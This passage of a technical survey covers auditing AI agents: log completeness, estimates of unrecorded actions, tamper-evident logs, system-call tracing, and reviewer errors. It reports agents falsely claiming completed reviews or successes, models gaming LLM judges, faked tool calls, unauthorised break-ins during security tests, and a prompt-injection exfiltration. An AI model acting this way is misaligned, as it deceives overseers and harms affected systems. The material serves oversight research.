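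$S_{\text{rel}}$ is the set of actions that matter for the audit, and $S_{\text{cov}}$ is the subset for which the log preserves at least one detail. For an action $s$, $F_{\text{obs}}(s)$ is the set of details an auditor needs to reconstruct its outward effect, and $\hat{F}(s)$ is the set the log provides.

Suppose the billing block sent 40 reminders, and an auditor needs four details about each: the tool, the recipient, the time and the result. A log that lists all 40 calls but records only the tool name for each has a coverage rate of 1 and a fidelity of 0.25. A log that records all four details for ten reminders and omits the other 30 has a coverage rate of 0.25 and a fidelity of 1.

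It's less clear how to score a log that contains only the block's code. The definitions allow one entry to count as a partial observation of several actions. An auditor could argue that the code covers all 40 reminders because it names the tool, or that it covers none because it doesn't show that any email went out. A coverage rate for an agent that writes code means little unless whoever reports it explains how they counted loops.

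High averages can also hide a critical omission. Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a detail missing from every relevant entry, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule. If the company forbids reminders to customers who are disputing a bill, overseers can't check compliance from a log that omits recipients, however many thousands of entries it has.

The hardest part of the coverage rate to obtain is $|S_{\text{rel}}|$, the number of relevant actions that actually took place, because it can't be determined from an incomplete log.

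### An agent with a batch tool

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, avoided this problem by building test environments that kept their own complete ledger of actions, defined as tool calls that changed the environment or sent data out. The ledger was inaccessible to the logs under test.

In one experiment, an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled queues of tickets about customers and orders. It could call tools directly or use a batch tool, which ran a script of many operations in a single call. Theodoro had predicted that 5% to 30% of the actions would go through the batch tool, but the agent sent 85.6% of its 1,283 actions that way. The tool calls passed through a program called the gateway. Its log and the harness's transcript each had one entry per script, containing the script's text.

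This figure comes from one model doing one kind of office work, so it isn't a typical rate. The share is higher by design for some agents. A CodeAct agent, for example, acts only by writing code, so all of its actions could be inside blocks like these.

### Estimating the missing actions from two lists

If two incomplete records cover the same period, the overlap between them can help estimate how many actions both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

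Suppose a log contains 80 actions. A second record, made by examining the state of the environment at the end, shows the effects of 60 actions, and 48 actions appear in both. Together the two records show 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different actions. The log caught 48 of the 60 actions in the end-state record, or 80%. If it caught 80% of all the actions too, its 80 entries are 80% of the total, which must be 100:

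$$\hat{N} = \frac{80 \times 60}{48} = 100$$

An estimated eight actions appear in neither record. You get this number by multiplying the 32 actions found only in the log by the 12 found only in the end state, then dividing by the 48 found in both.

The step from "80% of those 60" to "80% of everything" assumes independence, meaning that the log is just as likely to record an action that the end state shows as one that it doesn't. If the log tends to miss actions that leave no mark on the end state, the true total is above 100. In the extreme case, the agent might have taken another 50 actions by a route that neither the log nor the end state reflects. The three counts would still be 80, 60 and 48, and the estimate would still be 100.

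### The live test

Theodoro tested the method on a system that really lost records. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, making each tool call at the same point as in the original. The programs produced one log, and the servers they called produced another. Each log passed through its own relay program on the way to storage. In the main test, Theodoro shut down both relays at the same moment and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later.

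The third record was the environment's end state, which showed who had last changed each item and which messages had gone out. It missed about 40% of the actions, because later actions had overwritten or undone them. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them appeared in none of the three records.

The estimate treated the two logs combined as one list and the end state as the other. Its 95% interval was a range meant to contain the true number in 95% of cases. Theodoro planned 300 runs and excluded 23 because of technical faults, such as calls made too late. Many of these faults coincided with the test laptop going to sleep or running low on battery. In the remaining 277 runs, the interval contained the true number 269 times, or 97%.

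If the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the result is 269 out of 300, or just under 90%. Theodoro had decided in advance that the success rate had to be at least 90% even at the low end of its margin of error. The usable runs met that target, with a low end of 94.4%, but counting the exclusions as failures lowers it to 85.7%, which misses the target. The exclusions probably didn't inflate the success rate much, though. Twenty of the excluded runs had left full records, and when Theodoro later scored them, the interval was right in 19.

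The estimate had a median error of about four actions. Counting every action that appeared in any of the records typically fell short by 22, and using only the calling programs' own log fell short by 62.

Without the end state, the range estimated from the two logs contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. The same outage had hit both logs, so their overlap was little help in estimating what both had missed. For example, if an outage removes the same 20 of 100 actions from two otherwise complete logs, each contains the same 80, and the formula gives 80 × 80 / 80 = 80. The end state was useful because it missed actions for a different reason, even though it missed more of them than either log did.

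Over all the usable runs, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both logs had lost and 60.4% of the others, so the independence assumption held well on average. This was partly because each run combined 24 sessions with different starting times, so the outage hit some sessions early and others late. The timing matters because early work is more likely to be overwritten. The end state showed only 44% of the actions from the first fifth of a session, compared with 81% from the last fifth. An overseer with a single long session could not average over early and late outages in this way.

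The live test also had no batch tool, so its good result doesn't apply to an agent that works through scripts unless something records each action inside those scripts.

### How the estimate fails without warning

In four earlier experiments, Theodoro deleted entries from complete logs to see what would make the method fail. These experiments used a related model with three logs. The table gives the share of trials in which the 95% interval contained the true number.

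| Fault | With the fault | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Records matched by what the action did, customer tickets | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| Records matched by what the action did, infrastructure tickets | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| Logs have one entry per script | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| A log loses all of a script's entries together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| Losses are a fifth higher for actions that the end state can't show | 18.7% | about 95% |
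| Logs lose 12 actions in a row | 55.9% | about 95% |

The first fault arises when logs don't share an identifier for each action. If an agent restarts the same server twice and each of two logs is missing a different restart, an auditor who matches entries by their effect will mistake the two remaining entries for records of the same restart. The auditor will then overestimate how much the logs overlap.

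The fifth fault is the most worrying because the intervals were barely wider than usual, so an auditor would see a precise estimate and have no reason to doubt it. This fault could easily arise with real agents. For example, a tool that only sends messages might write its log entries through a less reliable route than a tool that edits records.

Theodoro gives six conditions for relying on the estimate:

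- No counter that numbers every action is available. If there is one, reading it is simpler.
- Exact identifiers link the entries for the same action in different logs.
- On every route that an action can take, at least two logs list actions individually, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
- One record is of a different kind from the others, such as the end state.
- That record shows the actions the other logs lost together about as often as it shows the rest.
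- The interval is wide enough to allow for losses in blocks.

Someone has to check the assumptions behind an estimate of missing actions by examining how the system works, because the estimate looks much the same whether or not they hold. Even with a perfect estimate, an investigator might know that eight actions are missing but not whether one of them deleted a database.

### Tamper evidence and completeness

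Many logging systems for agents are advertised as tamper-evident, meaning that anyone can detect a change to an existing entry. They usually use a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and each entry's hash is computed from both the entry and the previous hash. If someone changes entry 500, its hash and all later hashes no longer match.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists four kinds of interference that such a system should detect: editing entries, deleting them, changing their order, and showing different histories to different people. It also says that once an attacker controls the computer that writes the log, the system can protect older entries but can't guarantee that new ones are true.

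Completeness is a separate property, which means that the log has an entry for everything that should be there. An action that nobody logged breaks no link in the chain, so if an agent logs only half its actions, its chain will still pass every check. A chain that has lost its most recent entries will also pass, because it looks just like a shorter chain, unless someone has kept a copy of its latest fingerprint elsewhere.

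In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a system that decides whether an agent's tool call may go ahead and adds each decision to a hash chain in a database. Shaw set up a weakened version in which the database confirmed each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed the database in each of five runs. Seven decisions that had already reached the callers disappeared from the database, but every chain still passed verification.

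The normal version saves each decision before it answers, and does not answer if the save fails. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks, Shaw found an entry for every answered request.

Saving first means the chain can contain calls that never ran. In these runs, 287 requests had an entry but got no answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the caller's two-second deadline. An auditor can conclude from such an entry that the system approved a call, but not that it took place.

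To test for completeness, an auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses the example of a firm whose agent sends emails. All external mail has to pass through the firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own delivery log. An auditor can compare the two logs, looking for deliveries missing from the agent's log and for entries in the agent's log with no matching delivery. This comparison can't find an email that bypassed the gateway.

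### Recording each action inside a block

The most direct remedy for the billing example is to log each tool call inside the block separately. The harness or a gateway can do this, because the call has to leave the agent's code to reach the tool. Nian and colleagues describe one such system, Aegis, which intercepts every tool call, checks it against a policy, and records the tool's name, full arguments, output and time. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds for 1% of calls. At the median, 200 calls in a row would take an extra 1.7 seconds, about as long as a quick reply from a language model.

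Stronger guarantees take more time. In Shaw's system, saving the entry takes about 45% of the server's time for each decision when the load is light. Each customer has a single chain, which can add only one entry at a time, and one customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays became too long. At that rate, a loop of 200 calls would take at least 3.4 seconds. Shaw took all the measurements on one laptop, so a production server might be faster.

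These individual entries also improve the estimate of missing actions. When Theodoro added one record per scripted action to the batch-tool experiment, the share of correct intervals rose from 75.9% to 94.9%.

However, this method covers only the tools that the harness provides, and a script can often act without them. If the agent's code includes `os.remove("report.csv")`, Python deletes the file directly, without a tool call for the gateway to intercept.

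### Writing down the intention first

If a harness logs an action only after it finishes, a crash partway through leaves no entry for that action. In *LogAct*, a design from researchers at Meta (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026), the harness saves each action the model proposes to a durable log as an intention before running it. Other programs, called voters, can read the intention and vote on whether to run the action. If the decision is yes, the harness logs the decision, runs the action and logs the result. Under the default policy, the action goes ahead without any votes, but the harness still logs the intention first.

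If a crash leaves an intention in the log with no result, the overseer can't tell from the log whether the action ran in full, in part or not at all. LogAct doesn't rerun the action automatically, because that could repeat a payment or an email. It logs the restart, and the model proposes steps to inspect the environment and decide what remains to be done. Those steps go through the same log. Only one intention can be in progress at a time, so the uncertainty is limited to one block of code.

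A single block of code may contain hundreds of actions. Balakrishnan and colleagues had an agent compute a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, for each of 2,000 folders, and stopped it when it ran too slowly. A second agent couldn't tell from the first one's intentions how far the loop had got, so it counted the lines in the output file and found that 1,184 folders were done. It then processed the other 816 in a single block, which appears in the log as one intention and one result. If the loop had sent emails instead of writing lines to a file, the second agent might have had no record to count.

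LogAct adds little overhead. In a task that took about 30 seconds, the log grew to less than 80 kilobytes, 70 of which were the agent's standing instructions. Logging and voting took little time compared with the model's responses. If LogAct also logged each tool call, a crash would leave uncertainty about a single call instead of a whole block, but this would require a save before every call.

### Numbering the entries

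Sequence numbers can reveal some missing entries. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes recorders at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, changes to the agent's memory and task delegation. Each recorder numbers the events on its channel. If an auditor finds entries 41, 42 and 44, entry 43 is missing. The gap shows that something happened but not what it was, as with gaps in a notebook's execution counters.

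*HANSARD* acknowledges that numbering helps only on channels that pass through a recorder. An action that goes around the recorder never gets a number, so it leaves no gap. Entries lost from the end of the sequence also leave no gap, unless another record shows how high the count went.

Theodoro compared a counter at the gateway with the three-log estimate, again by deleting entries from complete logs. When the logs lost entries one by one at random, both methods gave correct intervals about 95% of the time, and the counter's intervals were a third narrower. The counter also stayed accurate when the logs lost more of the actions that the end state couldn't show, which had made the estimate unreliable. But when 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the counter's intervals were correct only 0.2% of the time, compared with 92.6% for the estimate. A system that has both a counter and an independent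 end-state record could use each to check the other.

### Tracing from the operating system

The recorder has to sit below the agent's code to catch a script that deletes a file directly. On an ordinary computer, a program can open a file, start another program or send data over a network only by making a request, known as a system call, to the core of the operating system. Security analysts already collect records of these calls after cyberattacks. *eAudit*, by Sekar, Kimm and Aich, names auditd and sysdig as the most popular tools for this on Linux.

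*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records the system calls made by an agent and any programs it starts, using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system. System calls are hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do, so the tool also captures the agent's conversation with the model before encryption and links the model's replies to the system calls that follow within about half a second. If an agent runs a build script that starts ten other programs, the harness may log one shell command, while AgentSight can record what all ten did.

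In one test, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server during a software build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. A second language model correctly identified the merged events as an attack.

AgentSight follows only the agent's own process and its descendants, so it can miss delayed effects. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules an hourly task. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler runs the task. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, which may have exited long before. To catch such effects, AgentLoupe labels every file the agent writes. When another program opens or runs a labeled file, that program inherits the label, and an auditor can follow it back to the original exchange with the model.

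Both teams measured how much longer tasks took with tracing switched on:

| Task | AgentSight, original test | AgentSight, repeated by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These are averages of three runs in the original test and five in the later one. Agents take different amounts of time on the same task anyway, so gaps of two or three percentage points may mean little. The accuracy of the labels is a bigger unknown, because Bao and colleagues demonstrated AgentLoupe on two attacks and haven't measured how often it misses a link or labels something unrelated.

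Tracing also leaves gaps. If a script sends an encrypted request to an outside database, the system calls show a connection and some scrambled data, but not which rows the request deleted. The database's own log would be a better source. Tracing also misses most changes to the interpreter's variables, such as when an agent runs `readings.pop()` to remove an item from a list, because they mostly happen in memory the program already has, without any system call.

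## What reviewers and graders get wrong when they read only the transcript

People tend to read a transcript as a story in which a corrected attempt replaces a failed one, but the interpreter keeps the effects of both. They can therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion from lines that are already in the log, and a fuller log doesn't help with that.

### A table that loses 100 extra rows

Suppose an agent is building a model that predicts machine faults from a table of sensor readings. The agent's interpreter is persistent, and the transcript contains all the code and output. Earlier, the agent defined a function, `evaluate`, that trains the model on four-fifths of the rows and tests it on the rest.

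```python
df = pd.read_csv("readings.csv")               # action 1
print(len(df))                                 #   prints 1000

df = df.dropna(subset=["fault"])               # action 2
print(1000 - len(df), "rows dropped")          #   prints 50 rows dropped

df = df.iloc[100:]                             # action 3
X = df[["temp", "presure"]]                    #   KeyError
print("accuracy:", evaluate(X, df["fault"]))

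df = df.iloc[100:]                             # action 4
X = df[["temp", "pressure"]]
print("accuracy:", evaluate(X, df["fault"]))   #   prints accuracy: 0.91
```

The second action removes rows with no fault label. In the third, the agent tries to discard the first 100 remaining readings, taken while the machine was warming up. The first line removes them, but a misspelt column name in a later line stops the action. The agent corrects the spelling and reruns the whole block, which removes another 100 readings.

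| After action | Rows, counting only successful blocks | Rows in the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 950 | 950 |
| 3 (error) | 950 | 850 |
| 4 | 850 | 750 |

A reviewer can't detect the problem from the accuracy. The agent tested the model on 150 rows instead of 170, and a score from so few rows has a standard error of more than two percentage points anyway.

A careful reader could still have caught the mistake from the line `df = df.iloc[100:]`. It assigns the result back to `df`, so running it twice removes twice as many rows. The error message contains the column name `presure`, which appears only in the next line, so the rows must already have been removed. The fourth action then removes rows again without reloading the file. If the agent had written `trimmed = df.iloc[100:]` and used `trimmed` from then on, the rerun would have been harmless.

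This is an untraced change, because a reader could work out the 750 from the transcript alone. *Plainbook* (2026), a paper on a notebook system where users write steps in plain language, suggests why readers miss such changes. Rereading a passage of narration doesn't change its meaning, so a user who can't see the variables may be baffled when repeating a step changes the result.

### Other wrong inferences

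Readers can also wrongly assume that the agent used the latest definition of a function. Suppose an agent writes a function that treats readings more than three standard deviations from the mean as outliers, and uses it to filter the data. Fifteen actions later, it redefines the function with a limit of two for a plot. A reviewer who searches the transcript for the function's name may find the second version first and conclude that the agent filtered the data at two. To avoid this mistake, the reviewer has to find the version that was defined when the agent filtered the data.

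Silence is ambiguous too. If the harness returns only printed output, neither of these lines produces any:

```python
df.drop_duplicates()
df.drop_duplicates(inplace=True)
```

In pandas, `df.drop_duplicates()` returns a new table without the duplicates and leaves `df` as it was, so the result is lost unless it is assigned to a variable. `df.drop_duplicates(inplace=True)` removes the duplicates from `df` itself. Neither command prints anything when more code follows it in the same notebook cell. A reviewer who takes the lack of output to mean that nothing changed will be wrong about the second command, and one who assumes that every clean-up command worked will be wrong about the first.

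Readers may also mistake claims in an agent's closing summary for observations. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often such claims are false. The researchers gave 12 models five review jobs, such as checking a billing service's code for security problems. All the files fit within each model's context. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent or a subagent.

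By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those runs the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to use subagents made complete reviews more common. But when a review was incomplete, the final report didn't mention it in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

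Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that had opened every file. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates probably overstate the problem in everyday work.

Smyth and colleagues could measure this because the transcripts showed which files each agent had opened. An overseer could run the same check, but one who read only the closing message would have believed most of the incomplete reviews.

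Readers sometimes give an agent too little credit. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, lists mistakes in its own annotations, including claims that the agent hadn't carried out a task even though its tool calls and file edits may have happened outside the chat log.

### How well people follow program state

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people can work out the interpreter's state from reading an agent's transcript. The closest evidence is about people using notebooks.

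*Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions* replayed 666 logs of real notebook sessions and found potential errors from out-of-date values in 117 of them, or 18%. Only a sample of the 117 was inspected by hand, so not all are confirmed errors, but several in the sample showed clear confusion and wasted effort. These users had written the code themselves and could print any variable, which a transcript reader can't do.

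Reading someone else's work seems harder than reading your own. One participant in *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* felt nervous while trying to understand a collaborator's notebook that changed its variables many times, explaining, "I don't know if I've reset the state".

A user study in *Tidynote* (2026) suggests that the confusion comes largely from how notebooks run code. Its notebook system enforces linear execution, so a cell's result depends on the cells above it and not on the order in which the user clicks. Participants still jumped between cells, but none mentioned being confused about the state, and all 13 notebooks gave the same results when the researchers reran them. The researchers hadn't explicitly asked about confusion, so some participants may have been confused without mentioning it.

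Reviewers also do poorly when someone is trying to mislead them. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors were not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research.

### Grading the transcript or the final state

A grader can check the final state of the environment instead of relying on the transcript. In tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a program compares that state with the one the task should have produced. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used these results to find agents that reported success when they had failed. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

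Advani examined 1,730 failed runs by eight models and classified 616 of them, or 36%, as false successes. The classification relied on phrases in the agent's last message and agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

Five language models then judged a selection of transcripts. Advani scored them by how often a judge found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's closing message. With the message included, the same model scored 0.58. Telling it exactly what the task required didn't help, and it scored 0.63. The judges were old by the standards of late 2026, and newer models may do better.

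We can learn little about judges from Advani's results on a second benchmark, AppWorld, where the best score was 0.54. Advani takes that score as further evidence that judges fail, but every run in the test had failed, and the comparison was between agents that claimed success and agents that admitted failure. A perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, and scored 0.5.

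The same comparison is more informative on tau2-bench, where the judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30. Judges that ignored the agents' claims would have scored about 0.5. These judges were much more likely to believe that a failed agent had succeeded if it claimed success than if it admitted failure.

A simple classifier based on words and word pairs would lead reviewers to 72% of the false successes if they could check only a tenth of the runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half its warnings were false alarms, and it was much less accurate when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It detects typical wording and doesn't check the state.

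Grading the final state can also miss errors, because someone has to decide which state to check. In the 1,000-row session, `readings.csv` still has all its rows and the agent has reported a plausible accuracy, so a grader that checked only the files and the answer would pass the run. To catch the error, the grader would have to count the rows of `df` in the interpreter or recompute the accuracy from a correctly trimmed table.

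### The case for reading logs anyway

Kirgis and colleagues argue against relying on pass-or-fail scores, mainly with evidence from the airline part of τ-Bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, had language models judge from the logs whether those failures were fair, and checked each case by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed: nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

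The benchmark's strictest score is the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. Averaged over 13 agents, it rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 flawed tasks. These averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing tasks that agents almost never pass raises the average whether the tasks are broken or just hard, so the evidence that these were broken comes from checking the logs by hand.

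If tau2-bench inherited any of these flaws, then in some of Advani's airline "false successes" the agent did the job correctly, reported it truthfully and failed because the answer key was wrong.

An agent can also reach a correct final state through a bad process, which a check of the result alone would miss. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check, in 27% to 78% of reported successes on τ-Bench. Other agents have found a benchmark's answers online, or copied a fix from a later version of the code they were supposed to repair.

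Kirgis and colleagues argue that people use benchmarks to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a shortcut depending on a quirk of the test won't carry over. They are replying to the objection that a win should count however the agent achieved it, since finding an unexpected shortcut shows a kind of ability.

A harder objection is that long logs need language models to read them, which brings back the problem of unreliable graders. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Whether they are right depends on what the grader is asked. Advani's judges did badly at deciding whether an agent had succeeded, which requires knowing the final state. Smyth and colleagues asked which files the agent had opened, which a program could answer from the tool calls without judgement.

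### Evidence from outside the agent's control

Graders can use the transcript and the state of the environment together. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a testing system called HarnessAudit that combines a record of the agent's actions with snapshots of the environment before and after the run. Its 210 tasks cover eight areas, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Most tasks use a small database created for that run, which the system saves at the end. For software tasks, the system keeps the working files and can run tests on them.

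The agents see their goal and tools but not the grading rules, which the system loads only after the run ends. A grader can then check an agent's claim that it issued a refund against the refunds in the final database. Of the 1,647 checks on whether agents completed their tasks, 1,364 use fixed rules and 283 rely on a language model.

Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness. This table shows three of them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

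| Model and harness | Task completion | Staying within permissions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

Gemini had the highest overall score, 0.41, although the paper's text gives the highest as 0.32. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code completed the most work but broke many more rules than Gemini. An evaluator who looked only at completed tasks would have ranked it above Gemini.

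The scoring exaggerates this contrast. It deducts 0.30 for each serious violation and 0.15 for each minor one, regardless of the length of the run. Calling an unnecessary tool counts as a minor violation, so seven such calls are enough to reduce a category's score to zero. An agent that does more will therefore tend to score worse on permissions, even if it is no more careless per action.

The evidence is also less independent than Liu and colleagues suggest when they say it comes from channels that agents "cannot manipulate or anticipate". For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, the system takes the list of tool calls from session files that those harnesses write, so the list is only as secure as the files. The final database is a better cross-check, but neither it nor the saved files would include a table that existed only in an interpreter's memory. The main experiments also don't compare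 verdicts with and without the snapshots, so they can't show how many errors a transcript-only grader would have made.

### When the instructions in the transcript were false

A transcript can contain a false statement that the agent didn't write. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. A reviewer who believed the instructions would have mistaken each break-in for a harmless exercise.

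These cases were hard to find even once Anthropic knew what to look for. It first had an AI agent search for the relevant transcripts, scanned about 141,000 of them, and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set in August 2026, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

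Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other cases as serious. A reader can work out from signs like these that the instructions are wrong, but only by checking the instructions rather than assuming they are true.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of things Claude did, such as submitting a form on a real website when it shouldn't have. None of the categories covers false reports about the state of a system, which are a different problem.

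### Training on rewards from transcript readers

These errors matter more when a grader's verdict is also a training reward. If a grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing account of it, training will reinforce both, and the account is usually easier to produce.

Recent experiments show models exploiting such graders. In *Gaia2* (2026), researchers trained an agent with rewards from a checking program that relied partly on a language model. The agent learned to write tool calls that confused the language model into accepting them, until the researchers added a check on style. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which a model ended up producing only empty opening phrases. Its judge kept rewarding these, even though it was comparing them with a correct reference solution.

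An agent's stated reasoning can mislead graders that read whole transcripts. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing an agent's reasoning while holding its actions and observations fixed raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

Testing a judge against human labels beforehand may not reveal how unreliable it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted it until it agreed with people on 80% of a small set of examples, but it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set. In the same paper, an optimiser that used a judge's scores to improve another system's prompt learned to pad every explanation with words the judge favoured.

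Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways that training could have produced the false claims in their review tasks. Graders may have rewarded reports that only looked complete. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, in which case the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it.

OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Without results for o3 on the same tasks, it isn't clear whether the new training helped.

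An agent that expects a grader to read its transcript may also try to falsify it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

Some training systems now have the grader check the environment directly. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes one called ProRe, in which a model breaks the evaluation into small checks and runs them in the live environment. According to the survey, this makes rewards significantly more precise than reading a log does. In the 1,000-row session, a check on the length of `df` would have returned 750 when the task called for 850.

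## Preventing mismatches by constraining or resetting the interpreter

Designers can keep the interpreter out of states that a reader wouldn't expect, so that readers don't have to trace every change. Some notebook systems rerun every cell that an edit affects. Others undo or prevent runs whose results wouldn't match those from running the cells from top to bottom. An agent's harness can also discard all variables after each action, so that none carry over to the next.

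### Notebooks that rerun dependent cells

When a user changes a cell in a reactive notebook, the software also reruns the cells that depend on it, a little like a spreadsheet. Pluto does this for Julia, a language for scientific computing, and marimo does it for Python.

According to its documentation, marimo finds the dependencies between cells by reading their code without running it. For each cell, it lists the global variables the cell defines and those it uses without defining. It then builds a graph with an arrow from one cell to another if the second uses a variable that the first defines. Running a cell also runs every cell that depends on it, directly or through other cells.

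```python
rate = 0.2             # cell A
total = 1000 * rate    # cell B
print(total)           # cell C  prints 200.0
```

Here the arrows go from A to B and from B to C. If the user changes the rate to 0.1 and runs A, marimo also runs B and C, and the output becomes 100.0. The health policy researchers who forgot to rerun their statistical test could not have made that mistake in marimo if it had detected that the test depended on the edited cell.

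marimo also won't run a notebook in which two cells assign the same variable, which rules out the earlier example where a top cell set `rate` to 0.2 and a bottom cell set it to 0.1. When a user deletes a cell, marimo removes the variables that the cell introduced, as *Plainbook* points out, so a deleted function can't linger in memory.

This method tracks names, so it misses code that changes a value without assigning to its name. In Freund and colleagues' version of the calibration example, the readings are a column in a table called `df`. One cell loads the table, another multiplies the column by 1.8, and a third plots it. Marimo treats the calibration cell as only using `df`, like the plot cell, so it records no dependency between the two. If the user changes the factor to 1.85 and reruns the calibration cell, marimo doesn't update the plot, and the new factor multiplies readings that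 were already multiplied by the old one.

### Where reactive notebooks fail

*When Do Reactive Notebooks Fail to React?* presents Rex, a set of tests that each consist of a notebook, an edit, and the cells that have to rerun afterwards. Rex includes 38 edits to 12 notebooks from machine-learning papers, and 87 small artificial tests. The researchers tried marimo, Observable (a system for JavaScript) and IPyflow, which watches Python code as it runs and tries to follow in-place changes. They didn't test Pluto, and they ran marimo and Observable only on the artificial notebooks.

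All the systems reacted correctly when an edit changed a plain assignment. marimo and Observable also blocked notebooks that assigned a variable in two cells, which the researchers count as a success because the user knows that something is wrong. When code changed another cell's data in place, both systems ran it without a warning, although neither supports such changes. The user would then have an out-of-date notebook, which the system is meant to prevent.

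IPyflow handled 34 of 45 artificial in-place changes and 16 of 20 in the real notebooks. In one failure, the edit added a function that removes rows from the table it receives, and called it on the notebook's main table. The table had a different name inside the function, and IPyflow didn't detect that both names referred to the same table, so it left the later cells with results from the full table.

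In the real notebooks, IPyflow also ran an average of 2.8 times as many cells as necessary. One notebook trained three unrelated neural networks, and a small edit to one of them caused more than 1,500 seconds of needless retraining.

None of the three systems tracks files. In the 15 tests that involved files, random numbers or other state outside Python's variables, IPyflow gave no warning, though it happened to rerun the right cells in two of them. marimo ran ten of these tests and failed them all.

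Restarting the kernel, deleting every file the notebook had created and running all the cells again worked, but in the real notebooks this meant running 3.3 times the minimum number of cells. Rerunning only the edited cell and those below it was not always enough. In one notebook, the edited cell expanded a dataset in place, so rerunning it expanded the dataset a second time unless an earlier cell reloaded the data first.

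### FlowBook's rules

FlowBook, a Jupyter plug-in by Freund and colleagues, lets users run cells in any order, but it checks each run afterwards and undoes any that breaks a rule.

Before a cell runs, FlowBook saves a copy of the variables. During the run, it records what the cell reads. Afterwards it compares the variables with the saved copy to find what changed, including changes made through a second name or inside a library. For each cell $i$, this gives a read set $R_i$, the locations whose earlier values the cell used, and a write set $W_i$, the locations it wrote. A location is normally a whole variable, but each column of a pandas table counts separately, so cells that work on different columns don't conflict. A cell containing `x = 0; x = x + 1` has an empty read set, because it never uses the value `x` had before the cell ran.

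FlowBook accepts the run of cell $i$, in a notebook of $n$ cells, only if all four of these conditions hold:

- $R_i \cap W_i = \emptyset$: the cell doesn't overwrite anything it has read.
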